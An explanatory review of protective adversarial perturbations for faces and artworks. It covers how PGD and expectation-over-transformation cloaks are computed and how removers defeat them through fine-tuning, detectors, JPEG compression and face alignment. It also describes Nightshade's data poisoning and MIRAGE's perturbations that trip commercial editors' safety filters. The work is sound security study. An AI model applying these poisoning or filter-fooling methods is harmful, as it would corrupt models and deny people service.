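# Whether protective adversarial perturbations survive attempts to remove them

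## What protective perturbations are and how they are made

A protective perturbation is a small, computed change to an image or other input, made to stop an AI model from misusing it or to make a model behave more safely. Some are meant to protect photographs from facial recognition or AI editing, and others to protect artworks from generators that copy an artist's style. A person looking at the picture should barely notice the change. By 2024, people had downloaded tools of this kind more than a million times, according to *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024). Researchers disagree about whether the protection lasts once someone tries to remove it.

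The person or tool that adds the perturbation is the protector. The remover is the adversary who wants to use the picture as if nobody had protected it. (Papers vary here. The team behind one well-known tool, Glaze, describes it as a defence, while the teams behind the similar tools Mist and Anti-DreamBooth describe theirs as attacks.)

### Small changes that add up

The method comes from research on fooling neural networks. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that makes a network produce a wrong output but that a person doesn't notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) attributed this vulnerability to networks behaving too much like linear functions. A simple linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Raising each value by a tiny amount ε where its weight is positive, and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative,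 increases the total by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A 512 by 512 colour image has 786,432 values, so the total can change a lot even when ε is tiny. Random noise of the same strength has very little effect because its changes mostly cancel out.

The 2014 paper's "fast gradient sign method" uses the network's gradient, because a real network has no single weight per pixel. The gradient gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is). The method moves every pixel value once, by ε, in that direction. One image classifier misclassified 89.4% of the resulting pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

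Protective perturbations are calculated in the same way as adversarial attacks, but the model belongs to the adversary and the person at risk perturbs the picture.

### The budget and the search

The protector has a picture *x* and wants a change δ that does as much harm as possible to the model's task without spoiling the picture. For AI editing, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation*, write the usual problem roughly like this:

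maximize L( f(*x* + δ), f(*x*) ) over δ, with no entry of δ larger than ε

Here f is the editing model, and L is the distance between its edit of the protected picture and its edit of the original. The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The protector rarely knows which model the remover will use, so f has to be a stand-in, or surrogate model, usually a public one such as the image generator Stable Diffusion. A perturbation transfers if it also works on the remover's model.

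A common budget is 12/255. Image files store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each number change by up to 12 levels in either direction, a little under 5% of the range. A mid-grey pixel of (128, 128, 128) could become (140, 116, 140), which is faintly purple. That change would be visible across a large flat area, but a fine pattern of such changes over hair or brushwork mostly isn't. Few tools change every value by the full 12 levels. Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, ran eight older methods on photographs of faces at this budget, and their reported image-quality figures imply a typical change of four to five levels.

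The standard way to search for δ is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference method for attacks on classifiers. It repeats the one-step method with a much smaller step:

1. Start from δ = 0, or from a little random noise.
2. Run the perturbed picture through the surrogate and compute the loss.
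3. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient for every pixel value.
4. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction.
5. Clip every entry of δ that has gone beyond the budget back to the limit. (This is the "projection".)
6. Go back to step 2.

Each step updates the perturbation by δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε ). To move the output toward a chosen target, the protector subtracts the α · sign(∇L) term instead of adding it, which lowers the loss.

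Park and colleagues use 100 steps of one level each under the 12-level budget. A pixel value could reach its limit in 12 steps, but the remaining steps matter because the gradient changes as the other pixels move, so a value that has reached +12 may later do more harm at +7. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points on each of several small test images, and found that the runs ended in quite different perturbations with nearly the same loss. PGD therefore probably gets close to the best that any gradient-based search can do, but only against the model used in the calculation, which for a protector is the surrogate.

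Some tools instead base the budget on how different the altered picture looks from the original. Glaze measures this with LPIPS, a score that compares two pictures using features from a pretrained network, and adds a penalty to the objective when the score exceeds a limit.

### Inside an image generator

Most of the tools below target latent diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion. These models have an encoder, a denoiser and a decoder. The encoder compresses a picture into a much smaller array of numbers, called its latent. To train the denoiser, developers add random noise to a latent and have the denoiser predict that noise, with the squared error as the loss. The decoder turns a denoised latent back into a picture.

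To make a picture from text, the model starts with a random latent and removes predicted noise step by step, with the prompt guiding each prediction. To edit a photograph, it starts with the photograph's latent, with some noise added. The edit therefore depends on how the encoder converts the photograph into a latent.

Personalization means fine-tuning the generator on a few pictures so that it reproduces a particular person or style in new scenes. DreamBooth, a widely used method, ties the pictures to a rare word, so that after training the prompt "a photo of sks person" produces images of that person. LoRA needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Both methods normally adapt the denoiser and leave the encoder unchanged. According to the Glaze paper, copying a style can take as few as 20 artworks and under 20 minutes on an old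 consumer graphics card.

### What the tools attack

The early tools dealt with faces. A recognition network turns a face into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the embeddings of other photographs of the same person. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger et al., 2020) perturbs a user's photographs so that their embeddings move towards those of somebody else. It called this perturbation a cloak, a word that now covers any perturbation that makes a model learn or see a wrong identity or style. A recognition model trained on cloaked photographs learns the wrong features for the user, and then fails to recognize that person in an ordinary street-camera image. The original claim was at least 95% protection however the model was trained, and 100% against the commercial services of Microsoft, Amazon and Face++.

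Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, could not reproduce anything like that. They objected that large systems often don't train on each user, but compute embeddings with a fixed network and look for the nearest match in a gallery of known faces. They also objected that Fawkes's commercial tests had used a gallery of only 50 images. LowKey alters each gallery photograph to move its embedding as far as possible from the original in four networks at once, both with and without a blur. In a test with 100 protected people, Amazon's service correctly identified 93.7% of new photographs when the gallery was clean, 77.5% when Fawkes had protected it and 0.6% when LowKey had. For Microsoft's service, which does update its model on uploaded photographs, the figures were 90.5%, 74.2% and 0.1%.

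The simplest target in an image generator is the encoder. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) describes PhotoGuard, a tool with two versions. The simpler version searches for a δ that brings the latent of the protected photograph close to that of another image, such as a plain grey one, so an editing model starts from something like grey. Protection meant to make AI edits fail is called immunization. The paper claims that it prevents realistic edits by Stable Diffusion, but concedes that cropping, filters or a future model might defeat it.

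Mist can work in nearly the same way, by moving the latent of an artwork towards that of an unrelated target image. Its developers claimed that it would withstand even attempts to clean the picture with a generative model. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, argue that changing every feature wastes the perturbation budget, since an artist doesn't mind if a model learns to draw mountains. Glaze therefore first copies the artwork in a clearly different style, such as Van Gogh's, and then searches for a perturbation, called a cloak, that brings the features of the original close to those of the copy. Because both images have the same subject matter, the cloak changes mostly the features related to style. Shan and colleagues claimed success rates above 92% in normal conditions and above 85% against deliberate countermeasures, based mostly on artists' ratings.

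An attack on the encoder doesn't stop the model from following the text prompt. Salman and colleagues used a prompt about a wedding to edit a photograph of two men watching tennis. Even after the encoder attack, the output showed two men in wedding suits, with some visible damage. PhotoGuard's more computationally demanding version targets the final output, searching for a perturbation through the encoder, the denoising steps and the prompt together, and the suits disappear. This search needs so much memory that it could include only a few denoising steps.

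Other tools try to increase the denoiser's prediction error. AdvDM searches for a δ that raises the training loss, averaged over random draws of noise. This is meant to stop a model from extracting the features it needs to imitate a painting, but fine-tuning works against it by lowering the same loss. Anti-DreamBooth, made to prevent fake personalized images of people, therefore alternates between fine-tuning the surrogate on the pictures for a few steps and perturbing the pictures against the fine-tuned surrogate for a few steps.

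Raising the surrogate's error is a poor goal by itself. Park and colleagues compared several objectives in the same PGD loop. AdvDM's objective raised the error the most, yet the personalized model still reproduced the faces almost as well as it did from clean photographs (0.346 against 0.406 on their likeness score, where lower means better protection). An objective that pushed the errors of all the photographs in one shared direction raised the error less but brought the score down to 0.069. Their explanation, taken from earlier work, is that errors in different directions leave no consistent trace in the fine-tuned model, while a shared error becomes a bias that appears in everything it generates. They also trained a generator that produces such perturbations in about a second per picture, and claim it outperforms nine earlier methods.

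Nightshade targets a different party, the company that trains the base model. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) found that even a dataset of 600 million captioned images has relatively few examples of most concepts, with over 92% of those they checked appearing in the captions of fewer than 240,000 images. The tool can shift the features of car pictures towards those of cows while the pictures still look like cars. A model trained on enough of them draws a cow when asked for a car. The researchers claimed that fewer than 100 poisoned images could control what Stable Diffusion's newest model at the time drew for a chosen prompt.

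Unlearnable examples are training data with an imperceptible signal added across the whole set, so that a model trained on them performs badly on clean data. The claim was that this would make the data useless to anyone who trained on it without permission.

A newer approach targets not the generator but the filter that big commercial editors use to check each uploaded picture for forbidden content before editing it. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) perturb harmless photographs so that this filter mistakes them for forbidden content, such as gore, and refuses every edit. They claim success rates above 88% against the editors of OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose inner workings they could not examine.

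### When protection counts as surviving

The protector always acts first, perturbing the picture and then publishing it. The remover collects it, processes it in any way they like, and then edits it or trains a model on it. The protector can't change copies that have already been taken, which critics consider a decisive disadvantage.

A protective perturbation survives if, after the remover has done their best, misusing the protected picture still works less well than misusing an unprotected one. It matters little whether a trace of the perturbation remains in the file. The remover will use whichever filter works, so the protection has not survived if nine filters fail and a tenth restores the likeness.

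Park and colleagues' results show why protection should be measured as the gap between scores on unprotected and protected photographs. Their likeness score is the similarity between generated and real faces, multiplied by the share of generated images in which a detector finds a face. Without any processing, personalization scored 0.406 on unprotected photographs and 0.172 on photographs protected with PhotoGuard, a gap of 0.234. When the remover first saved the photographs as JPEG files at quality 75, the scores were 0.420 and 0.408, a gap of 0.012. That gap is negligible because the test used only ten faces, and the unprotected score alone varied between 0.389 and 0.437 depending on the processing. Without the unprotected score for comparison, a reader could not tell whether the protected score of 0.408 was good or bad.

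### Why the usual scores mislead

Much of the literature scores protection by how bad the output looks. *Location Matters* (2026), a study of face protection, lists four measures: the similarity between generated and real faces, the share of outputs with no detectable face, and two image-quality scores, SER-FIQ for faces and BRISQUE, which rises as a picture gets more artifacts. But a person can still be recognizable in a low-quality picture. In Park and colleagues' comparison, a method called SDS raised BRISQUE from 14.4 without protection to 22.8, which would normally count as protection, but it also raised the likeness score from 0.443 to 0.498, meaning the faces became more recognizable. Anti-DreamBooth lowered both scores, producing cleaner images (10.0) with a weaker likeness (0.311). *Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory* (2025) also warns against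 judging protection by quality scores, since a tool that redirects a model to another person's face can succeed even when the pictures are good.

A second common test of protection measures how much the edit of a protected picture differs from the edit of the original. Salman and colleagues used it for PhotoGuard, and *BlurGuard* (2025) uses it with LPIPS and two similar scores, SSIM for structure and FID for whole sets of images. But a prompt has many valid results, so two edits can differ even when both succeed. Dong and colleagues give the example of the prompt "make her a witch", which added heavy witch make-up to the original photograph and a pointed hat to two protected copies. Protection had failed for both copies, yet they had very different scores, 14.50 and 21.32, on PSNR, a pixel-by-pixel measure where lower supposedly means better protection. Dong and colleagues would count an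 edit as blocked only if it doesn't do what the prompt asked or is too damaged to use. This seems right, though they leave the verdict to another AI model.

Scores that compare pictures with text also have problems. The usual score comes from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a caption. Dong and colleagues show it giving an unedited portrait a higher score for "wears a crown" than a portrait with the crown added. Such errors matter when interpreting *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (Tang, Ayambem and colleagues, 2025), which reports the surprising result that edits of protected pictures often match the prompt better than edits of unprotected ones. For PhotoGuard, the match was at least as good in 54% to 78% of pictures, depending on the task and the score. For Mist and Glaze it was 54% to 57%, which is close to what one would expect if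 the protection had no effect. An output can also match its prompt perfectly while showing a different person from the original, in which case the protection has worked. Tang and colleagues do show examples that keep the content of the original, so the finding is a real warning about PhotoGuard, but the percentages alone are not enough to support it.

The choice of score can reverse a conclusion. *PREEMPT* (2026) reports that routine processing is generally not enough to undo existing protections, while Park and colleagues found that light processing removes most of the effect of most methods. *PREEMPT* relies on semantic similarity, and protected pictures already scored 0.87 to 0.91 on that measure before any editing, against 1.00 for clean ones. A low score after processing may therefore show only that the perturbation is still there. Park and colleagues instead tested the misuse itself.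 Rankings of the tools are also unstable. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) ran existing methods through the same procedure and found that their performance varied with perturbation strength and task type.

For artistic style, both sides of the dispute use human judges. The Glaze team relied mainly on artists, because its automatic score detects only a change of genre and misses outputs that are just bad. Hönig and colleagues used human judgement alone. Their raters compared an image made from protected art after removal with one made from unprotected art, and chose the better image or the closer match to the artist's style. If the raters can't tell the two apart, the protection has not survived. The raters were paid online workers, since most of the artists approached were reluctant to join a study that might show the tools failing. Artists might well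 have spotted differences that the workers missed. Hönig and colleagues reply that people who buy art are often not artists either.

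## The view that protection fails because the protector acts first

The broadest argument against protective perturbations comes from research on face cloaks. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argued that no cloak can keep a person out of facial recognition systems permanently. They broke Fawkes and LowKey, but their main point is that the user has to commit to a cloak first, and the company that wants to recognize the user can respond at any later time.

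In their setting, a company scrapes a user's posted photographs, labels them with the user's name and builds a recognition system, which later has to name the user in a clean photograph. The user can cloak the posted photographs but has no control over the later one. (Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call the protector the attacker and the remover the defender.)

### The static and dynamic games

Security researchers often describe a contest like this as a game with fixed rules. In the static game, each side moves once:

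1. The protector cloaks a set of photographs and hands them over, correctly labelled.
2. The remover trains a recognition model on them, along with everyone else's photographs.
3. The remover runs the model on a new, clean photograph of the protector.

The protector wins if the model gives the wrong name and the cloaked photographs still look like the originals. Fawkes and LowKey were tested in roughly this way.

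The dynamic game repeats these steps in rounds. In each round the protector posts new photographs and may switch to a better cloak. The remover may switch to a better training method, and may train on everything collected in earlier rounds. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think this version fits facial recognition much better, because people keep posting and companies keep scraping.

The protector has a much harder task, because the cloak on a scraped photograph can't change and must defeat every method invented for as long as the face stays recognizable. That is a long time, since a model trained on pictures of somebody at 20 can still reliably recognize that person at 30. A single new method exposes every earlier picture whose cloak is vulnerable to it. Suppose a company discovers in 2026 a training method that resists all the cloaks people used up to 2024. It can train on the pictures it collected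 up to 2024 and ignore everything newer, so the user gains nothing from having switched to a stronger cloak in 2025.

### Why they deny that this is an arms race

Fawkes's developers saw the contest differently. In early 2021 they reported signs that Microsoft's Azure service had trained against Fawkes, and they quickly patched the tool, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026). Emily Wenger, one of the developers, described a "cat-and-mouse arms race" with Azure, according to UChicago CS, the news page of the University of Chicago's computer science department.

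Fawkes's patch could protect only photographs that people cloaked after installing it, not copies that Microsoft, or anyone else, might already have had. In an arms race, each side can counter the other's new weapons, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that the protector can never counter the remover's latest method, because the remover applies each new method to old pictures.

A company can also download the cloaking tool and check whether its model resists the results, but users usually can't test a cloak on the company's private model to find out whether it worked.

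### A remover who only waits

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested cloaks against two kinds of facial recognition company. The kind they call oblivious knows nothing about cloaks. It just keeps the photographs it has scraped and switches to a better recognition network when one comes out.

Their main experiments used FaceScrub, which has more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. For each celebrity, 70% of the photographs stood for pictures posted online and 30% for clean pictures taken later. The team cloaked all of one celebrity's posted photographs at the tool's strongest setting and left the other 529 celebrities' photographs uncloaked. They repeated this with 20 different celebrities and averaged the results.

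The recognition system used nearest-neighbour matching, giving each new photograph the name attached to the posted photograph with the closest embedding. The score was the error rate, the share of the celebrity's clean photographs that the system misidentified, so a high score means good protection.

Fawkes version 0.3 came out in July 2020 and had 500,000 downloads by the following April. It substantially raised the error rate on only one network, its own surrogate WebFace. Version 1.0 came out in April 2021 with a newer surrogate, Celeb1M. It produced a 100% error rate on that network and worked on three other established ones (VGG-Face, FaceNet and ArcFace). It failed against MagFace, a network from March 2021, and against a version of CLIP fine-tuned on faces.

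LowKey did better, working against all the conventional face networks, including MagFace. It failed only against the fine-tuned CLIP, which misidentified the user in just 16% of photographs.

Upgrading Fawkes didn't protect people who had already used an older version. When a user had cloaked half of their photographs with version 0.3 and the other half with version 1.0, the error rate on Celeb1M was 6%, compared with 100% when all of them were cloaked with version 1.0. A nearest-neighbour system needs only one close match, and although the version 1.0 photographs ended up far from the user's real embedding, the version 0.3 photographs stayed close to it.

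These results are weaker evidence about the effect of time than the paper suggests. MagFace was already a month old when Fawkes 1.0 came out, and OpenAI released CLIP in the same month as LowKey. The cloaks failed against networks that their developers hadn't targeted, some of which already existed.

The CLIP result also required more than waiting for a better model. Ordinary fine-tuning on faces produced a model that was over 95% accurate but had lost most of CLIP's resistance to cloaks. The team recovered much of that resistance by averaging the fine-tuned and original weights in a ratio of 60 to 40. A company that knew nothing about cloaks would have had less reason to do this, since it lowered accuracy to 92%. LowKey roughly doubled the error rate against this model, from about 8% to 16%, but a user whom the system still recognizes in 84% of photographs has very little protection.

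A separate experiment tested the effect of time more directly, using ordinary object recognition. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues computed perturbations against four networks from 2015 or earlier, with a budget of 16/255, and ran the pictures through networks from the following five years. A network from December 2015 fell from 76% accuracy on clean pictures to 8% on perturbed ones, while one from October 2020 fell from 83% to 57%. The perturbations' effect declined unevenly between those dates, and one network from May 2019 did about as badly as one from 2017. The team calls the perturbations nearly ineffective against later models, which is too strong for a loss of 26 percentage points. But the trend favours the remover, who needs only one network and can choose the most resistant.

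### A remover who uses the public tool

The adaptive remover doesn't wait. Fawkes is a free download and LowKey had a public website, so a company can cloak as many photographs as it likes without knowing how either tool works. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did so as follows:

1. They took the clean photographs of 265 FaceScrub celebrities, half of the total.
2. They ran the photographs through the tools, with Fawkes 0.3 cloaking all 265 people, LowKey 150 of them and Fawkes 1.0 only 50.
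3. They added a layer to the WebFace network that had to name the person in each photograph, and trained the whole network for 500 short steps on clean and cloaked photographs together.
4. They removed the extra layer and used the network for nearest-neighbour matching on people whose cloaked photographs it had never seen.

When a network trains on clean and cloaked copies of a photograph labelled with the same name, it learns to rely on features that the cloak doesn't alter. This is easier than adversarial training, the usual defence against adversarial attacks, because the cloak on a scraped photograph stays the same while the network trains. In adversarial training, the attacker keeps computing new perturbations against the updated model.

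Before this training, the cloaks produced error rates of 55% to 77% on WebFace, compared with 8% for unprotected users. ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a commentary on the paper, reports that the rates afterwards were 5% to 8% for both groups. The same network also resisted the cloaks on a second dataset, PubFig, which has 150 celebrities.

*FaceCure*, the code that the team released, includes exact error rates for one celebrity:

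| Recognition network | Fawkes 1.0 | LowKey |
|---|---|---|
| WebFace | 97% | 94% |
| Fawkes 1.0's own surrogate | 100% | not given |
| MagFace | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | not given | 24% |
| WebFace after training on cloaked photographs | 3% | 3% |

For one person, LowKey gave complete protection against MagFace and almost none against a much older network whose training data included cloaked faces. The exact values for a single person don't mean much, but the pattern matches the averages.

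The adaptive remover can also learn to detect cloaks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a small image classifier on clean and cloaked photographs of 25 people and tested it on photographs of 20 others. Its accuracy was 99.8% for LowKey and for Fawkes's strongest setting, and 99.1% for Fawkes's weakest. Shan and colleagues had expected Fawkes to resist detection because it computes a different pattern for every photograph. A detector trained only on Fawkes recognized LowKey's cloaks with 99.4% accuracy, but one trained on LowKey missed more than half of Fawkes's cloaked photographs. A company can use such a detector to discard cloaked photographs and keep any clean ones. Radiya-Dixit's team also worries that police might take an interest in people who use cloaks.

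A resistant network is less accurate on the great majority of people, who don't use cloaks, so companies might reject it on its own. The team therefore ran two networks. The system tries MagFace first and uses the resistant network only if MagFace finds no close match. Cloaks trigger this second check because they usually move a user's embeddings away from everybody's. The combined system was at least as accurate on clean photographs as MagFace alone, and fewer than 2% of those photographs needed both networks.

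Users could try to prevent the second check by cooperating. One person's cloaked photographs would imitate another person's real face, so that MagFace finds a close but wrong match. The company could then run the cloak detector on the matched photograph and ignore the match if the detector finds a cloak.

### Photographs without a cloak

In all these experiments, every photograph a user has online is assumed to be cloaked, which favors the protector. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single clean photograph among the cloaked ones could defeat the existing tools. Friends, employers and newspapers also post pictures of a user, and most people had pictures online before cloaks existed.

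Shan and colleagues had recognized the problem in their original Fawkes paper. They reported over 80% protection even when half of the photographs were clean, but only with an extra decoy identity. In *FoggySight*, Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2021) proposed a collective version, in which many people alter their photographs so that wrong faces fill someone else's list of likely matches. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reply that a company can restrict its collection to pictures posted before the first cloaking tools came out. That collection would contain no cloaks or decoys, and it would still include most adults. This is probably their most damaging point for current users, since it applies even to a perfect cloak.

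Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also argue that cloaks can do harm. Someone who cares about privacy might post photographs they would otherwise have kept offline, because they trust a tool to protect them. When the cloak fails, that person is easier to find than if the tool had never existed. This is plausible, but they don't measure how many users behave this way. Many Fawkes users would presumably have posted their photographs anyway, and for them the only harm from a failed cloak is some wasted effort and lower image quality.

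They would prefer legislation to restrict facial recognition. UChicago CS reported Wenger's view that companies will find loopholes in any regulation, and that tools like Fawkes fill the gap between what is legal and what people want. The ICLR commentary also favours a technical stopgap because laws take years. But a stopgap has to work in the meantime, and Fawkes 0.3 failed against most of the networks available when it came out.

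### What the argument depends on

The argument holds only if the remover keeps old copies, the pictures stay useful, and somebody eventually finds a method that defeats the cloak. Companies that scrape faces plainly keep old copies, and pictures of faces stay useful.

The third claim, that no such strategy can ever work, is a forecast that goes further than the experiments do. The dynamic game doesn't prove that every possible cloak will eventually be defeated. There is good reason to expect it, though, because a cloaked photograph has to remain recognizable to the user's friends, so it still contains the information that identifies the person. A network that relied on the same features as people do would recognize the person too.

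Some of Fawkes's developers came to accept much of this. In *SoK*, a survey of about 30 tools against facial recognition, Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2023) list the permanence of faces as a basic technical challenge. They write that a company can attack a protected photograph as often as it likes, and that the user loses if any attempt succeeds, whether after a month or a year. None of the tools they surveyed offered strong protection against systems that keep improving. They still see promise in corrupting the reference photographs that companies match against, but only if users can corrupt all of them, including those taken offline, and no existing tool does this.

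The argument is weaker for data that quickly lose their value. If a picture would be useful to the remover for only a month, the cloak has to defeat only the methods available that month. Even with faces, the user may need protection only temporarily. Someone hiding from a stalker this year benefits from a cloak that works until next year. In the dynamic game, that cloak counts as a failure, which is correct for a person who never wants to be identifiable.

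Protection might also last because nobody bothers to remove it. Shan and colleagues designed Fawkes to counter companies that want to recognize millions of people, not any particular person. Such a company loses little by missing the small minority who use cloaks. Ben Zhao, another of Fawkes's developers, told UChicago CS in 2020 that he expected short-term countermeasures but thought tools like it would still play a significant role in the long run.

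How reassuring this is depends on how much effort removal takes. The adaptive method needed only public photographs, the free tools and a short training run, and Microsoft may have done something similar within months of Fawkes's release. LightShed, a later program for removing cloaks from artworks, also learns from examples that its developers made with the public tools. The oblivious remover makes no special effort, since a company that replaces its network to get better accuracy may defeat old cloaks without knowing that they exist.

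Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention secret randomness for each user as a possible way to stop the adaptive remover. Their fine-tuned network succeeded because cloaks from the same tool are alike, so training on 265 people's cloaks also made it resistant to everyone else's. If each user's copy of the tool used a secret random value that changed the cloak enough, training a network to resist one person's cloak wouldn't help with another's. No existing tool did this, and they call designing one an open problem. The differences would have to be large, because a detector easily recognized Fawkes even though every photograph had its own pattern. Even a successful design wouldn't protect users from a company that waits for a better network.

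### Changing one's appearance instead

The order of moves reverses when a person alters what the camera sees, because the company has to deploy its system first and the person can then choose a disguise to suit it. Researchers have fooled recognition systems with specially printed glasses, stickers on hats, make-up and light projected onto the face. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues agree that this kind of contest, known as evasion, favours the person in disguise. Clean photographs already online don't matter, because the disguise is meant to prevent a match with them.

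The advantage is smaller in practice because the person usually can't examine the system and has to wear the disguise every time. Wenger and colleagues describe evasion as one-time protection, and point out that operators often add the pictures they search for to their reference collection, as US border authorities do with photographs of foreign travellers. If the operator stores the footage, it can also search it again in five years with a better network, and the person in the disguise will then have acted first.

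### Face cloaks in 2025 and 2026

Fawkes was still available to download in early 2026, according to BGR. The last figure its developers gave was more than 840,000 downloads by May 2022. New tools keep appearing. *Protego* (2025) aims to protect users even when their heads are turned, and *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) introduced an open-source cloak that needs only one photograph of the user.

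Recent results for the older tools are poor. *AuraMask* (2026), which presents visible, decorative filters as an alternative, reports a test of whether three recognition networks still match a protected photograph to its original. The networks matched 92%, nearly 100% and 64% of the photographs cloaked with Fawkes, and 97%, 97% and 47% of those protected with LowKey. Matching a photograph to its own original is easier than matching it to a new photograph, so these figures somewhat exaggerate the failure. In another test, which used different photographs of the same person, LowKey did as well as the best of the new filters and Fawkes did worse.

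*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026), the most thorough recent study, casts doubt on how researchers have tested most of the two tools' successors, though it doesn't retest either tool. It examined the developers' own evaluations of thirteen face-protection methods. A working recognition system finds the face, locates five landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, rotates and scales the face to a standard position, and crops it. Only one evaluation, of a method from 2021, included this alignment. In most of the others, the network received the whole photograph, or a simple box around the face, shrunk to fit.

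Parlayıcı and colleagues then ran the same protected photographs through both procedures. They tested two kinds of perturbation, a standard attack that spreads its budget evenly over the photograph and their own earlier method, which concentrates it on the face. An attack succeeded if the network no longer matched the protected photograph to the clean one. On three newer networks that had not been used to compute the perturbations, alignment cut the standard attack's success rate from 40.9% to 1.9% and their own method's from 75.5% to 35.1%. The result was similar for the standard attack on the commercial service Face++, where it succeeded 13.1% of the time, although the usual laboratory procedure had indicated 72%.

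Most of the loss came from resampling. Alignment samples the photograph at slightly different points and at a different scale, and fine perturbations depend on exactly which points the network receives. Shifting those points by half an output pixel, with nothing else changed, reduced the standard attack's success by 55.5 percentage points on one network. So a company may defeat a cloak by preparing photographs in the normal way, without waiting for a new model or even knowing that cloaks exist.

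The same study contains the best recent evidence for the protector. When Parlayıcı and colleagues included the alignment step in calculating the perturbation, as LowKey's developers had done in 2021, success on the three newer networks after alignment rose to 47.3% for the standard attack and 83.9% for their own method. They had computed these perturbations on networks from 2016 to 2019. A cloak can therefore work against some later networks, although the Fawkes results might suggest otherwise. But none of the networks in this test had been trained on cloaked faces, and such training was enough for Radiya-Dixit and colleagues to defeat LowKey.

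## The view that perturbations can be built to survive

Many people who build protective perturbations think the failures so far happened because designers computed the perturbation for an unaltered picture, which somebody then saved as a JPEG or shrank. If so, designers can address the problem by including such changes in the calculation. Parlayıcı and colleagues' experiment with face alignment fits this view, since the lost protection came back once the calculation included the alignment step.

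Early adversarial images often stopped fooling classifiers when the camera angle or lighting changed, which suggested that real systems might be safe. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) 3D-printed a turtle with a computed surface pattern, and a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints. Their method became the standard way to make protective perturbations robust.

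Optimists can also argue that a perturbation made of broad shapes should survive a website's compression and resizing. The website has to keep the photograph worth looking at, so these processes discard fine detail but preserve broad shapes and shading.

### Why an ordinary perturbation disappears

Shrinking is the simpler case. Suppose a perturbation changes two neighbouring pixel values by +12 and −12. If software halves the picture by averaging neighbours, the two changes cancel. If both changes are +12, the average also changes by +12. Nothing in PGD favours the second pattern when it runs on the full-size picture. PGD also keeps only the sign of each value's gradient, so its perturbations closely resemble random noise, and shrinking mostly averages them away.

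JPEG splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of patterns, from smooth shading to a fine chequerboard. It divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed number, generally a larger one for finer patterns, and rounds the result. If that number is 40 for some fine pattern, and the perturbation has raised the pattern's strength from 0 to 15, then 15/40 rounds to 0 and the saved file contains no trace of the change. According to *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), perturbations concentrate their energy in these fine patterns, and only 56.5% of it survives at quality 50.

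PhotoGuard's users soon faced this problem. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) showed that saving a photograph as a JPEG let an editor replace the background and keep the people, even when the photograph had PhotoGuard's more demanding kind of protection.

Putting JPEG inside the PGD loop doesn't work directly because JPEG rounds numbers. A tiny change to a number usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero and gives PGD no direction to move in. The usual fix is to round when computing the output but ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. *MetaCloak-JPEG* does this and wrongly claims to be the first method to learn perturbations that survive compression. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) had already listed several earlier ways of getting a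 gradient through JPEG. *MetaCloak-JPEG* also tested only four images and never trained a generator on the protected ones, so its explanation of the problem is stronger than its evidence for the solution.

The 2022 paper objected that such methods work only for the compression quality they simulate, so a perturbation computed for quality 50 fails at quality 75. It proposed keeping the perturbation out of fine patterns instead. But coarse patterns don't always last. *DIA* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2025) compressed 700 protected images at several qualities and measured how far each edit departed from the structure of the original picture. Edits of unprotected images scored 0.026. One version of the paper's own tool against AI editing scored 0.077 at quality 90, 0.056 at quality 80 and 0.046 at quality 70, while SDS, which also leaves coarse patterns, stayed at about 0.067 throughout. Even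 a perturbation that lasts can fail to protect anyone, since SDS made faces more recognizable in Park and colleagues' comparison.

### Averaging over transformations

Athalye and colleagues called their method expectation over transformation, or EOT. It replaces the loss on the untouched picture with the average loss over many processed copies:

maximize E[ L( f( t(*x* + δ) ), f(*x*) ) ] over δ, with no entry of δ larger than ε

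Here t is a random transformation, such as a JPEG save at a random quality, and E is the average over all the transformations the protector prepares for. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so each PGD step draws one or a few transformations, applies them to the protected picture and computes the gradient through them. In the shrinking example, the +12 and −12 pattern gets no gradient on steps that halve the picture, while the +12 and +12 pattern gets one on every step, so over a hundred steps the perturbation shifts towards patterns that survive.

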